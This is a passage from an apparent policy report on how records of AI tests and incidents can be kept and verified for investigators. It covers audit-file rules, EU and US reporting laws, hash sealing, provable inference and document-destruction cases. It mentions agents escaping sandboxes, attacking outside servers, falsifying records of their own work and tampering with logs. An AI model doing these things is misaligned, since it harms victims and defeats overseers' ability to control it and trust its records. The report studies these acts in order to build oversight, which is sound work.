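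The audit file must also include information about significant findings that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions. Without this rule, an auditor could keep only the evidence that supports her opinion. If a document is missing and someone later asks whether the work was done, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that it was, and her spoken assurance is not enough.

The auditor must complete the file within 14 days of releasing the report. After that, she may add to it but not delete from it, and each addition must include the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for it. She must keep the file for seven years, compared with five under section 1520. The 14-day limit replaced a 45-day one, taking effect for the largest audit firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 and for all others a year later. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would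 Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter deadline leaves less opportunity to alter a file improperly.

These rules would be easy to apply to outside assessors of AI companies. An assessor who concluded that a model behaved honestly would have to keep any transcripts that showed otherwise, along with any note in which a colleague disagreed. A later investigator could then see how the assessor had dealt with this evidence. But AS 1215 covers the auditor's file, not the client's books. A similar rule for AI assessors would preserve whatever the assessor had copied or written down, but the millions of transcripts the assessor never opened would remain subject to the developer's deletion schedule.

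### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep AI records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure, to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

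The duty comes with operating the system, so it covers the period before anyone notices a problem. But six months is short compared with the ten years that providers must keep technical documentation under Article 18. An investigator who starts work in the second year may find a full description of how the system should have worked but no record of what it did.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

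Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. Sidhu and colleagues give limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and while doing so it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities.

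Article 73's bar on altering a system is the closest thing in AI law to the aviation rule on wreckage, but it is weaker. An airline needs the board's release before it disposes of the evidence, while a provider only has to inform the authorities before it alters the system. Read literally, the bar also applies only to alterations made as part of an investigation, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a routine update that replaces the model the next day. Nor does the article require the provider to save a copy of the original system, which would let it repair the fault at once while preserving the original for investigators. And since Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, it presumably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

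Since August 2025, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate set of duties. Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signatories undertake to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and to keep the relevant information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, much longer than the period for high-risk systems. The retention commitment covers information gathered about incidents the company has identified, so it does not oblige the company to keep every transcript in case one later matters.

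The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the drafters meant planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool. An agent that accidentally escapes a private test does not fit that description well. Regulators have not yet settled how far the duties on general-purpose models apply when a released model misbehaves in a private test.

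### American laws that ask for a report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. As Sidhu and colleagues note, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

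A developer can write all of this from memory. Under SB 53's one retention rule, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule covers the company's safety framework and its published reports on its models, but not test transcripts.

The definition of an incident limits the duty further. In SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injury from the attack on Hugging Face. The clause on models that deceive their developers might cover such an attack, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and will require a report within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

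The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report incidents even when no one is injured. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, so a developer whose agent escaped from a test would probably have to report the escape, also within 72 hours. The report would need to include little beyond the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. The bill would give the official who receives the report no power to demand documents. It would also override the provisions on transparency, outside audits and incident reports in California's and New York's laws and in Illinois's SB 315. It will lapse in January, along with the two investigation-board bills, unless Congress passes it first.

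A reporting duty can still help preserve evidence indirectly. A company that has just reported a serious incident to a state agency would find it hard to persuade a judge that it foresaw no lawsuit, so it would be unwise to continue its scheduled deletions. But this works only if the company notices the incident and recognises it as reportable while the transcripts still exist.

### The order in New York Times v. OpenAI

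A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a court can go in overriding a company's deletion schedule. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and the courts combined them. To find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced or replaced their work, the publishers needed users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

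On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. A user who told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation could no longer rely on OpenAI to erase it on the usual schedule.

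That objection is serious, because the order covered a vast number of private conversations to save a much smaller number that might matter. But the publishers had a real interest in the logs, and nobody could identify the relevant conversations without keeping them all long enough to search. If a court waits until it knows exactly which records it needs, they may already have been deleted.

The court considered privacy again when the publishers asked to see the logs. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they first requested 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had preserved, and then accepted its offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

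Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found that it was protected by the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the logs. He also thought that users had a weaker claim than people who had been wiretapped, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Conversations that did not reproduce any article were relevant too, since they could show whether ChatGPT competed with the publishers in other ways.

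An investigator of an AI failure could use the same reasoning. If a sample contains only transcripts of an agent misbehaving, the investigator can't tell from it how often the agent behaved well or what distinguished the bad runs. If the company chooses the sample by searching for misbehaviour, any mistakes in the search will also affect the investigator's evidence.

The dispute over missing evidence continued after the preservation order. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented what it could search. The proposed sanctions could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations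 in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, and the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The order came more than 16 months after the first suit. For most of that time, the parties could disagree about what the general duty to preserve evidence required, while ordinary deletion continued. The order also concerned customers' conversations, so it does not directly protect the records of an internal test.

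### What a developer must keep from an internal test

Suppose a developer in California tests an unreleased agent on 1 March. The agent escapes its sandbox and copies files from another company's server, but nobody notices. On 31 March the developer deletes the transcripts on schedule. On 1 May the other company finds the intrusion and complains.

The developer has probably broken no preservation law. The duties on American auditors don't apply to it, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to keep transcripts in case an incident is discovered later. Europe's logging rules are not yet in force, and even then would mostly not cover a test of an unreleased model. The common-law duty began only when the developer could reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and Rule 37(e) offers no remedy for information lost before then. Section 1519 does not apply because nobody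 deleted the transcripts to obstruct an investigation.

The result could change if a monitoring system had flagged the intrusion on 2 March and a manager had read the alert. A court might well decide that the developer should have expected a claim from that day, and so had to save the transcripts, the network logs and probably the scorer and the agent's scaffolding. If nobody had read the alert, the lawyers would argue about what the developer ought to have known. The duty may therefore discourage careful monitoring, because a developer that monitors its agents closely may acquire it earlier than one that barely looks.

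The developer's duty is clearer from 1 May, when it must preserve any material it still holds that is relevant to the complaint. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal inquiry risks prison. For a training run, the relevant material might include saved versions of the model and the program that rewarded its behaviour, but the developer could dispute how much of this it was reasonable to keep.

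If the agent had tried to escape and failed, there would have been no victim and probably no foreseeable lawsuit, so the developer could have deleted the transcripts immediately, even though they might explain a successful escape a few months later. By contrast, an airline's duty to preserve evidence covers reportable incidents as well as accidents.

To close this gap, a legislature would have to make the test itself trigger the duty, as an audit does under section 1520. A requirement to keep records for at least one year after each test would have preserved the transcripts in the example.

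## Who holds the records and how their integrity is shown

A law requiring developers to keep test records for a year would still leave the records with the developers. An investigator who arrived in the tenth month would have to rely on the company's assurance that nobody had edited the files and that she had all the relevant ones. She needs to check the records' integrity (whether they are unchanged since they were made or sealed) and completeness (what share of the relevant records she has). Cryptography can settle most disputes about integrity, but it helps much less with completeness, which depends mainly on who holds the records and when they got them.

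### Four custody arrangements

| Arrangement | What the investigator can check | What she cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps everything and shows selections | Whether the selected records agree with each other and with outsiders' logs | Whether the selection is fair |
| Investigators work on the company's premises | The results of their own searches, and the staff's explanations of gaps | Whether the systems they can search hold everything, or any new question after they leave |
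| The investigator receives copies | Any question the copies can answer, as often as she likes | What the company left out or changed before copying |
| A neutral third party holds sealed copies | Whether the company's present version matches the deposited one | Whether the record was accurate when deposited, or whether some activity was never recorded |

Companies usually prefer to show investigators only selected records, since this best protects their secrets. An investigator can still catch some omissions by comparing these with the victim's records. If the victim's server logged 40 intrusions and the company's transcripts cover only 35, she knows to ask about the other five. But this comparison can't reveal missing records of attacks that failed before reaching the victim, or missing messages between engineers.

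An investigator working on the company's premises can follow a lead without requesting each file, though the company still decides which systems she can search. The researchers at OpenAI worked largely from datasets that the company had assembled. If investigators have to leave evidence on the premises, a second team can't check it.

Copies solve that problem but make the investigator a custodian too. She has to protect them from theft, and the company can accuse her of altering them.

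A third party is most useful if it receives the records as the company creates them, before anyone knows which will matter. If it receives them only after an incident, the company has had time to choose what to deposit. A neutral third party with the technical capacity is hard to find. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying an agent's computing hardware could help oversee agents that no central deployer runs. These companies could also store records, but some may not be neutral, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

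### Evidence collected before there is a court

War-crimes investigators have long had to preserve evidence without knowing who would use it. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. Syria had not joined the court, so the prosecutor had no general power to investigate there. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

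The IIIM collects and analyses evidence of the most serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011. It prepares case files for any court that has jurisdiction or may acquire it later, but it cannot prosecute anyone itself. Its terms of reference require it to gather evidence of innocence as well as guilt. In practice it has mostly helped national prosecutors in Europe, who can try some crimes committed abroad under their own countries' laws.

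The IIIM had no power to force Syria to cooperate, and President Assad's government kept it out of the country. Its head first visited Damascus after that government fell in December 2024. For eight years the IIIM built its archive from other sources, such as refugees, activists and foreign governments. This would be harder for an AI archive because outsiders rarely have copies of a developer's transcripts. Still, the example suggests that someone could begin preserving evidence for an investigation board before Congress settles the board's powers.

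Even public evidence can disappear. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) reports that 619 of the 5,396 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube items cited in the organisation's reports since 2007, or 11 percent, were gone. The figure excludes anything removed before its researchers found it. YouTube reported that in early 2020 about half of the videos its automated systems flagged and removed had never been viewed. Much of this was probably spam, but nobody outside the company could tell how much was evidence.

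The platforms may still have had copies of the content they removed. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that legal limits on how long it could hold removed content varied with the type of abuse, and YouTube once restored material two years after taking it down. National police can often compel a platform to produce removed content, but international investigators lack that power. Human Rights Watch knew of no case of a company showing removed content to independent researchers or journalists without reposting it.

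The Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, saved posts to its own servers so that it wouldn't depend on the platforms. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the group also ran a program each month to check which originals had disappeared. The removal rate for its YouTube material rose from 13 to 20 percent in the first half of 2020. An outsider without copies might not have known that anything was missing.

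American law already makes some companies send copies to a third party. Platforms must report child sexual exploitation material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit with a legal right to hold it indefinitely. As of 2020, platforms also had to preserve the material themselves for 90 days. Congress extended that to a year in 2024. Human Rights Watch thinks a similar body could hold evidence of war crimes. The comparison is useful for AI because the law names a custodian in advance, but platforms still have to recognise the material before they can send it.

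### From collection to verification

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) explains how to turn material found online into evidence that a court might accept. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and issued the final edition in 2022.

The work has six phases, which investigators often repeat: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. In the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether an item seems relevant and reliable, whether it is safe to download, and whether someone is likely to remove it. If removal is likely, they save the best version available and look for a better one later.

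An investigator gathering evidence for court should collect at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the full page. The protocol also recommends saving any embedded videos, metadata such as the upload time, and context such as comments. She records who collected the item, when, and from which computer. Then she calculates a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that can later show whether the file has changed.

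During preservation, she leaves this evidentiary copy untouched and does her analysis on a separate working copy. She keeps at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one in a different place, and periodically checks the hashes of a random sample of files to detect decay. She also maintains the chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court's technical rules require this record in chronological order, along with the identities of the source and original author.

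A perfectly preserved video can still be fake or misleading, so investigators verify it after preserving it. They examine the source, the file's technical details and its content. They might ask whether the uploader could have been there, whether the metadata fits the claimed date, and whether the buildings match satellite images.

Most of this would transfer easily to AI investigations. A company that sends an investigator a summary of a transcript is giving her the equivalent of a screenshot, when she needs the original file and its metadata. If she uses AI agents to read the transcripts, they should work only on copies. Verifying a transcript means checking it against outside records, such as a victim's logs. The protocol concerns material that anyone can find online, so it offers little help when the company holding the records refuses access.

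### Sealing a record

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A company can seal its records in four steps:

1. It hashes each record as soon as its system writes it.
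2. It sends the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the record. Without this step, a company could edit a July transcript in October, calculate a new hash and claim that the hash dated from July.
3. It adds the hash to an append-only log, in which each entry also includes the hash of the entry before. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change all the later ones, and the result will not match the timestamps.
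4. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. This structure is a hash tree (or Merkle tree), and the last hash is its root. The company can deposit the root alone to seal every record below it.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a simplified one. Four records give the number of files an agent copied in each of four hours: 12, 40, 7 and 95. Hashing a record means multiplying it by 37, adding 11 and keeping the last three digits. Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 13, adding the results and keeping the last three digits. In October someone changes the third record from 7 to 0.

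| | Sealed in July | Recalculated in October |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four records | 455, 491, 270, 526 | 455, 491, 011, 526 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 568 | 568 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 728 | 915 |
| Root | 440 | 871 |

If a third party has held the final hash, 440, since July, the investigator knows that the October records are not the ones the company sealed. If the third party also kept the intermediate hashes, she can trace the change to the third record.

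She can also check one record without seeing the others. Given the original third record, she calculates 270, combines it with 526 to get 728, and then combines 568 with 728 to get 440. A tree with a million records would take about 20 such steps, so a company could show her one transcript and prove that it belonged to the sealed set without disclosing the rest.

A forger could easily match the toy hash, because 1,007 files would also give 270. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so finding a forgery that matches is infeasible in practice.

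Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public append-only logs, so that nobody can secretly issue a false one. A log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive. Sealing is fast, since an ordinary computer can hash a transcript of 10 million tokens in about a second.

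### False and missing records

Sealing protects a record only from later changes. If an agent alters its log at two o'clock and the company seals it at three, the hash will match the altered version. The best protection is for software outside the agent's control to record and seal each event as it happens. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity if someone programmed or compromised them to do so, and that an attacker who knows what a company reports could design an attack to stay out of the reports. They suggest that every component of an agent may have to meet a tamper-resistance requirement before a company can use it, although how to do this efficiently for large volumes of data is still an open research problem.

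A hash also cannot show that the set of records is complete. If a company discards one of 1,000 transcripts before hashing the other 999, the hash tree will still verify. Numbering runs in advance lets an investigator notice a missing run, but not one the company started outside the numbering system.

An investigator needs an independent measure of activity to find unrecorded runs. The simplest is probably the computing bill. If a company paid for 10,000 hours of GPU time and its transcripts account for 8,000, it should be able to explain the other 2,000.

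*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a much more thorough check, in which devices on the cables of an AI data centre would hash all traffic going in and out, and a separate facility designed to protect privacy would check the traffic against the rules. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work through the monitored cables. The design uses passive splitters in the optical fibre so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplies. If an agent attacked an outside server, investigators could in principle look for traffic that no disclosed transcript explained. The plan still needs a demonstration device, and it would not cover cables the company failed to declare.

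### Proving which model wrote the text

A sealed transcript might name a model that did not write it. The company could have substituted a cheaper model, or a person could have written the text. *Sable* (2026), a paper on checking AI outputs, lists four kinds of evidence of which model ran: trusted hardware, a rerun by another party, statistical fingerprints of the calculation, and a cryptographic proof. The cryptographic proof is the only one that anyone can check at any later time without having the model's weights or trusting a hardware manufacturer.

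On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for making such proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic built it with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model would give that answer to that question, without revealing the weights.

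Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, processed about 110 tokens a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Making proofs required roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with standard software. FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to do this with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

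The prototype is still far from useful for an agent's transcript, because it cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens at once. Suppose engineers removed that limit and the time and storage needed per token stayed the same, which is optimistic. A transcript of 10 million tokens would then take one GPU about 25 hours to prove. The proofs would fill about 183 gigabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the text, and checking them would take another 46 hours.

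FlashProve also works only on a version of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers and always picks the most probable token. Commercial services generally use floating-point numbers, which cause the rounding differences that make exact replay difficult. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched in full. An investigator therefore couldn't use FlashProve on old transcripts unless the developer had been running the provable version from the start.

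It is also uncertain whether the software matches the protocol exactly. Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a formal system, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Help Net Security says that someone has to compare them by hand. The code is public, but Anthropic does not maintain it and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

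Other designs give up some certainty or aim at production systems:

- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that seals the whole calculation and only then chooses which parts to prove, so a cheat cannot know what to get right. If a check covers 10 of 80 parts, it has a 12.5 percent chance of catching one false part. Over 20 separate cheats the chance rises to 93 percent. This suits a customer who sends many requests better than an investigator with one crucial transcript.
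- Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report adding only 0.97 percent to the provider's running time on Llama 2, an older Meta model. They also report up to 48 percent better resistance to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needed a GPU to check the result, which is an experimental comparison and not a promise that every attack will fail.
- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out to prove the floating-point calculation that a commercial service actually performs, while hiding the model's architecture as well as its weights.

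*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of researchers in the field, says real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Even a perfect proof would not establish that a transcript records what originally happened. *FlashProve-Next* says its proof shows that the provider has a valid calculation, not which GPU performed it, and that a provider could redo the calculation later but would save nothing by doing so. But a company that wants to hide an attack is unlikely to be trying to save money. It could rerun the real model until it got a harmless transcript, then truthfully prove that the model wrote it. It could also invent the replies from outside servers, since the proof treats them as input. The proof therefore needs a timestamp from the day of the original run, and investigators still need the victim's logs.

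A proof about the model also doesn't cover the software around it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's Fable as an example. In June 2026, Fable's documentation described a classifier (a program that sorts requests) that would silently degrade the model's behaviour if it detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. If such a classifier worked by changing the model's instructions, a proof could be valid even though the model performed worse than the user expected.

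### The risks of outside copies

The best reason to keep weights inside the company is the risk of theft. Stolen weights are more dangerous than a stolen transcript, which reveals only one run, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes its work on keeping both weights and users' data inside specially protected servers. Keeping a second full copy of the weights elsewhere would undo part of that work.

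For most purposes, a custodian needs only the hash of the weights. The company can keep the weights and let investigators run the model on its premises, and they can use the hash to detect a substituted model. But nobody can rebuild deleted weights from a hash, so after a severe incident the custodian could also hold an encrypted copy. The key could be divided between the company, the custodian and a court so that any two of them could open the copy. The company could not then block an inquiry by destroying its part of the key, and a thief would need parts from two holders. Storage would be a minor obstacle, since a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each.

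Trade secrets are a more common objection to sharing transcripts, which may reveal how a company builds its agents and tests. A company can address much of this by making each line a separate record in the hash tree, then blacking out sensitive lines and supplying only their hashes. The investigator can see where lines are missing and confirm that the rest are unchanged. If a judge later orders the company to produce a missing line, the judge can use its hash to check that it is genuine. Someone could guess the contents of a short line, such as a name, and test whether the hash matches. Adding a long random number to each line before hashing prevents this.

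Companies may report less if they expect a report to expose their secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that this can be avoided. Its rules combine compulsory reporting with the removal of identifying details and protection from punishment for people who report. That protection would probably be easier to extend to an engineer than to a company, whose agents may be recognisable from the incident alone.

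Transcripts of internal tests are the best records to place with an outside custodian, because they contain little personal data and are the records the developer has the strongest motive to withhold. The custodian would have to store them at least as securely as the developer does.

For customers' conversations, the company could deposit only the hashes, because people who confided in one company did not agree to let another organisation hold a copy. When a user asked it to delete a conversation, the company would erase the text and the random number but leave the hash and the date of deletion in the log. An investigator could still see that the company had deleted, say, 3,000 conversations from the week of an incident, and ask how many of those deletions users had requested.

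## Destroying, altering and withholding records

Outside copies and seals matter most when a company has a reason to destroy, alter or withhold its records. Most of the well-documented cases predate AI agents, but two involve cars running automated driving software, and in both the company's own data was the best evidence of what the software did.

### Arthur Andersen and the Enron papers

In October 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen began shredding papers about Enron, an energy company it audited, which went bankrupt that December. Andersen's written policy called for much of this destruction. It required staff to keep the working papers that supported the final audit opinion and discard drafts, personal notes and most other material. Two Andersen executives defended the practice to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (*Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*,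 2002), saying that all large audit firms did the same because leftover drafts could confuse people about what the auditor had concluded.

In *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, the government's lawyers Clement, Wray and Collery quote an exception to the policy: "in cases of threatened litigation, no related information will be destroyed". The policy gave investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, as an example. On 9 October Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's lawyers, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day Michael Odom, a partner, told colleagues that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and litigation began a day later, "that's great". Temple sent a reminder about the policy on 12 October.

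On 19 October, Andersen received a copy of the SEC's letter to Enron. Four days later David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, called an urgent meeting and told his team to comply with the firm's document retention policy. He later told House investigators that nobody at the firm had asked him about compliance before that autumn. CNN/Money's *Another Andersen memo found* (2002) reports that an e-mail of 24 October told staff to work overtime if necessary to comply.

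In *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP*, the appeals judge Higginbotham (2004) describes a chart of the waste paper that left Andersen's Houston office during 2001. The weight stayed fairly steady, below 500 pounds, until 25 October, when it jumped to almost 2,500. Prosecutors said staff also deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other electronic documents, at least three times the usual number. Staff stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

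Andersen itself disclosed the destruction to the Justice Department and the SEC on 4 January 2002, and to Congress and the public six days later. It then dismissed Duncan. The disclosure was to its credit, but the SEC had already demanded the documents, so the firm would probably have had to explain soon why some were missing.

Much of the evidence survived, including Temple's notes, the e-mails about the policy and about 1,660 boxes of desk files. Andersen also promised to give investigators any documents and e-mails it could reconstruct, according to UPI's *Hill begins scrutiny of Enron and Andersen* (2002). At its trial the firm argued that nobody trying to remove embarrassing papers would have left so many behind, and that the Houston staff were tidying up before their supervisors visited from Chicago. The number of surviving boxes is weak evidence either way, because a few missing pages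 could matter more than everything that was kept. The waste-paper chart was similarly limited, since it showed how much paper had gone and when, but not what was on it.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy documents. The jury had declared itself deadlocked after seven days, but the judge sent it back and it reached a verdict after three more. The court sentenced Andersen to five years' probation and fined it $500,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge had allowed the jury to convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She had also not required a link between the destruction and any particular proceeding.

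The Supreme Court reversed the firm's conviction without finding that the shredding was innocent, and prosecutors did not try the firm again. Duncan, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2002, later withdrew his plea. The reversal did little for Andersen because its clients had left after the indictment. Greenhouse, in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*, reports that the firm had shrunk from 28,000 American employees to a skeleton staff. By then Congress had enacted the Sarbanes-Oxley offences.

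The most revealing evidence was that Arthur Andersen suddenly enforced a document retention policy that its Enron team had largely ignored. An investigator of an AI failure should therefore ask for the developer's written deletion schedule and also how much the company deleted each day before and after it learned of the incident. A cloud provider's storage records could help her check the answer.

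### KPMG's revised audit files

Altered records can be harder to notice than missing ones, because the file is where it should be and looks complete. The accounting firm KPMG had a strong motive to improve its files because the PCAOB, which inspects American auditors, had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior staff responded.

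In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought a confidential list of the audits the regulator planned to inspect that year. Staff apparently changed no files as a result, because KPMG had already locked nearly all of them against editing.

The next leak came early enough for KPMG to revise its audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion, telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had issued its reports on these audits, but the 45 days that auditors then had to assemble their final files had not run out. Sweet and others reviewed the files of seven banks and suggested revisions. To hide the reason for the review, a partner told colleagues that it was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

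The inspection results improved greatly. The PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, a subject on which it had often found fault. It considered two of the audits Sweet had reviewed so successful that it wanted to find out why.

Wada supplied another list, of 47 audits, in February 2017. Sweet warned one of the partners responsible for them, who suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone could revise the relevant files. The PCAOB then inspected KPMG's 2016 audits of ten other banks, which KPMG had not had a chance to prepare, and found deficiencies in how six of them treated bad loans. These were different banks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the leaked list had made KPMG's work look much better than it was.

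KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and had to hire an independent consultant (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The SEC also charged six people, including Sweet and Wada (SEC, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*). KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report.

KPMG learned from the 2015 leak which files the inspectors would read, but too late to edit them. The 2016 leak came early enough for it to do so. An AI developer that knows which transcripts an assessor will read could edit them too, so the assessor should choose her sample only after the developer has sealed the full set of transcripts.

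The SEC's order also covers cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. When the firm began to investigate, it told staff to preserve their documents. One partner still deleted text messages in which a junior partner had sent him answers. The messages were also on the junior partner's phone, and he encouraged the junior partner to delete them and falsely say it was an accident.

Some auditors had also edited the web links to their exams to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. An investigator who saw only a list of passes would have noticed nothing wrong. AI agents can mislead investigators in a similar way by falsifying the record of their own work, as agents did in the Hugging Face case.

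KPMG's American and Colombian firms both altered documents. The PCAOB later sanctioned the Colombian firm, which admitted improper alterations in connection with a 2016 inspection.

### The secondary graves after Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and murdered more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys. They buried many of the victims in mass graves near where they had killed them. That autumn they dug up several of these graves with heavy machinery and moved the bodies to smaller, more remote sites.

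American aerial photographs showed roughly when the ground had been disturbed. Investigators for the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal then matched soil, cartridge cases and strips of cloth from the original graves to the later ones. DNA analysis eventually identified parts of the same person's body in different graves. When the tribunal convicted General Radislav Krstić in 2001, its judges reasoned that nobody would have needed to hide the bodies this way if most of the men had died in combat.

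The people who moved the bodies left some evidence at the first site and carried some to the second, so the concealment connected the two sites. By contrast, someone who moves or edits a digital file may leave no lasting trace unless another system has recorded the change.

### Cruise's account of its robotaxi crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her under the taxi for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

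A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise was eager for the public to know this. It showed journalists a video that ended before its taxi dragged the woman. Early press reports therefore said the taxi had been unable to avoid a woman thrown into its path, which was true but left out the dragging, for which Cruise's software was responsible.

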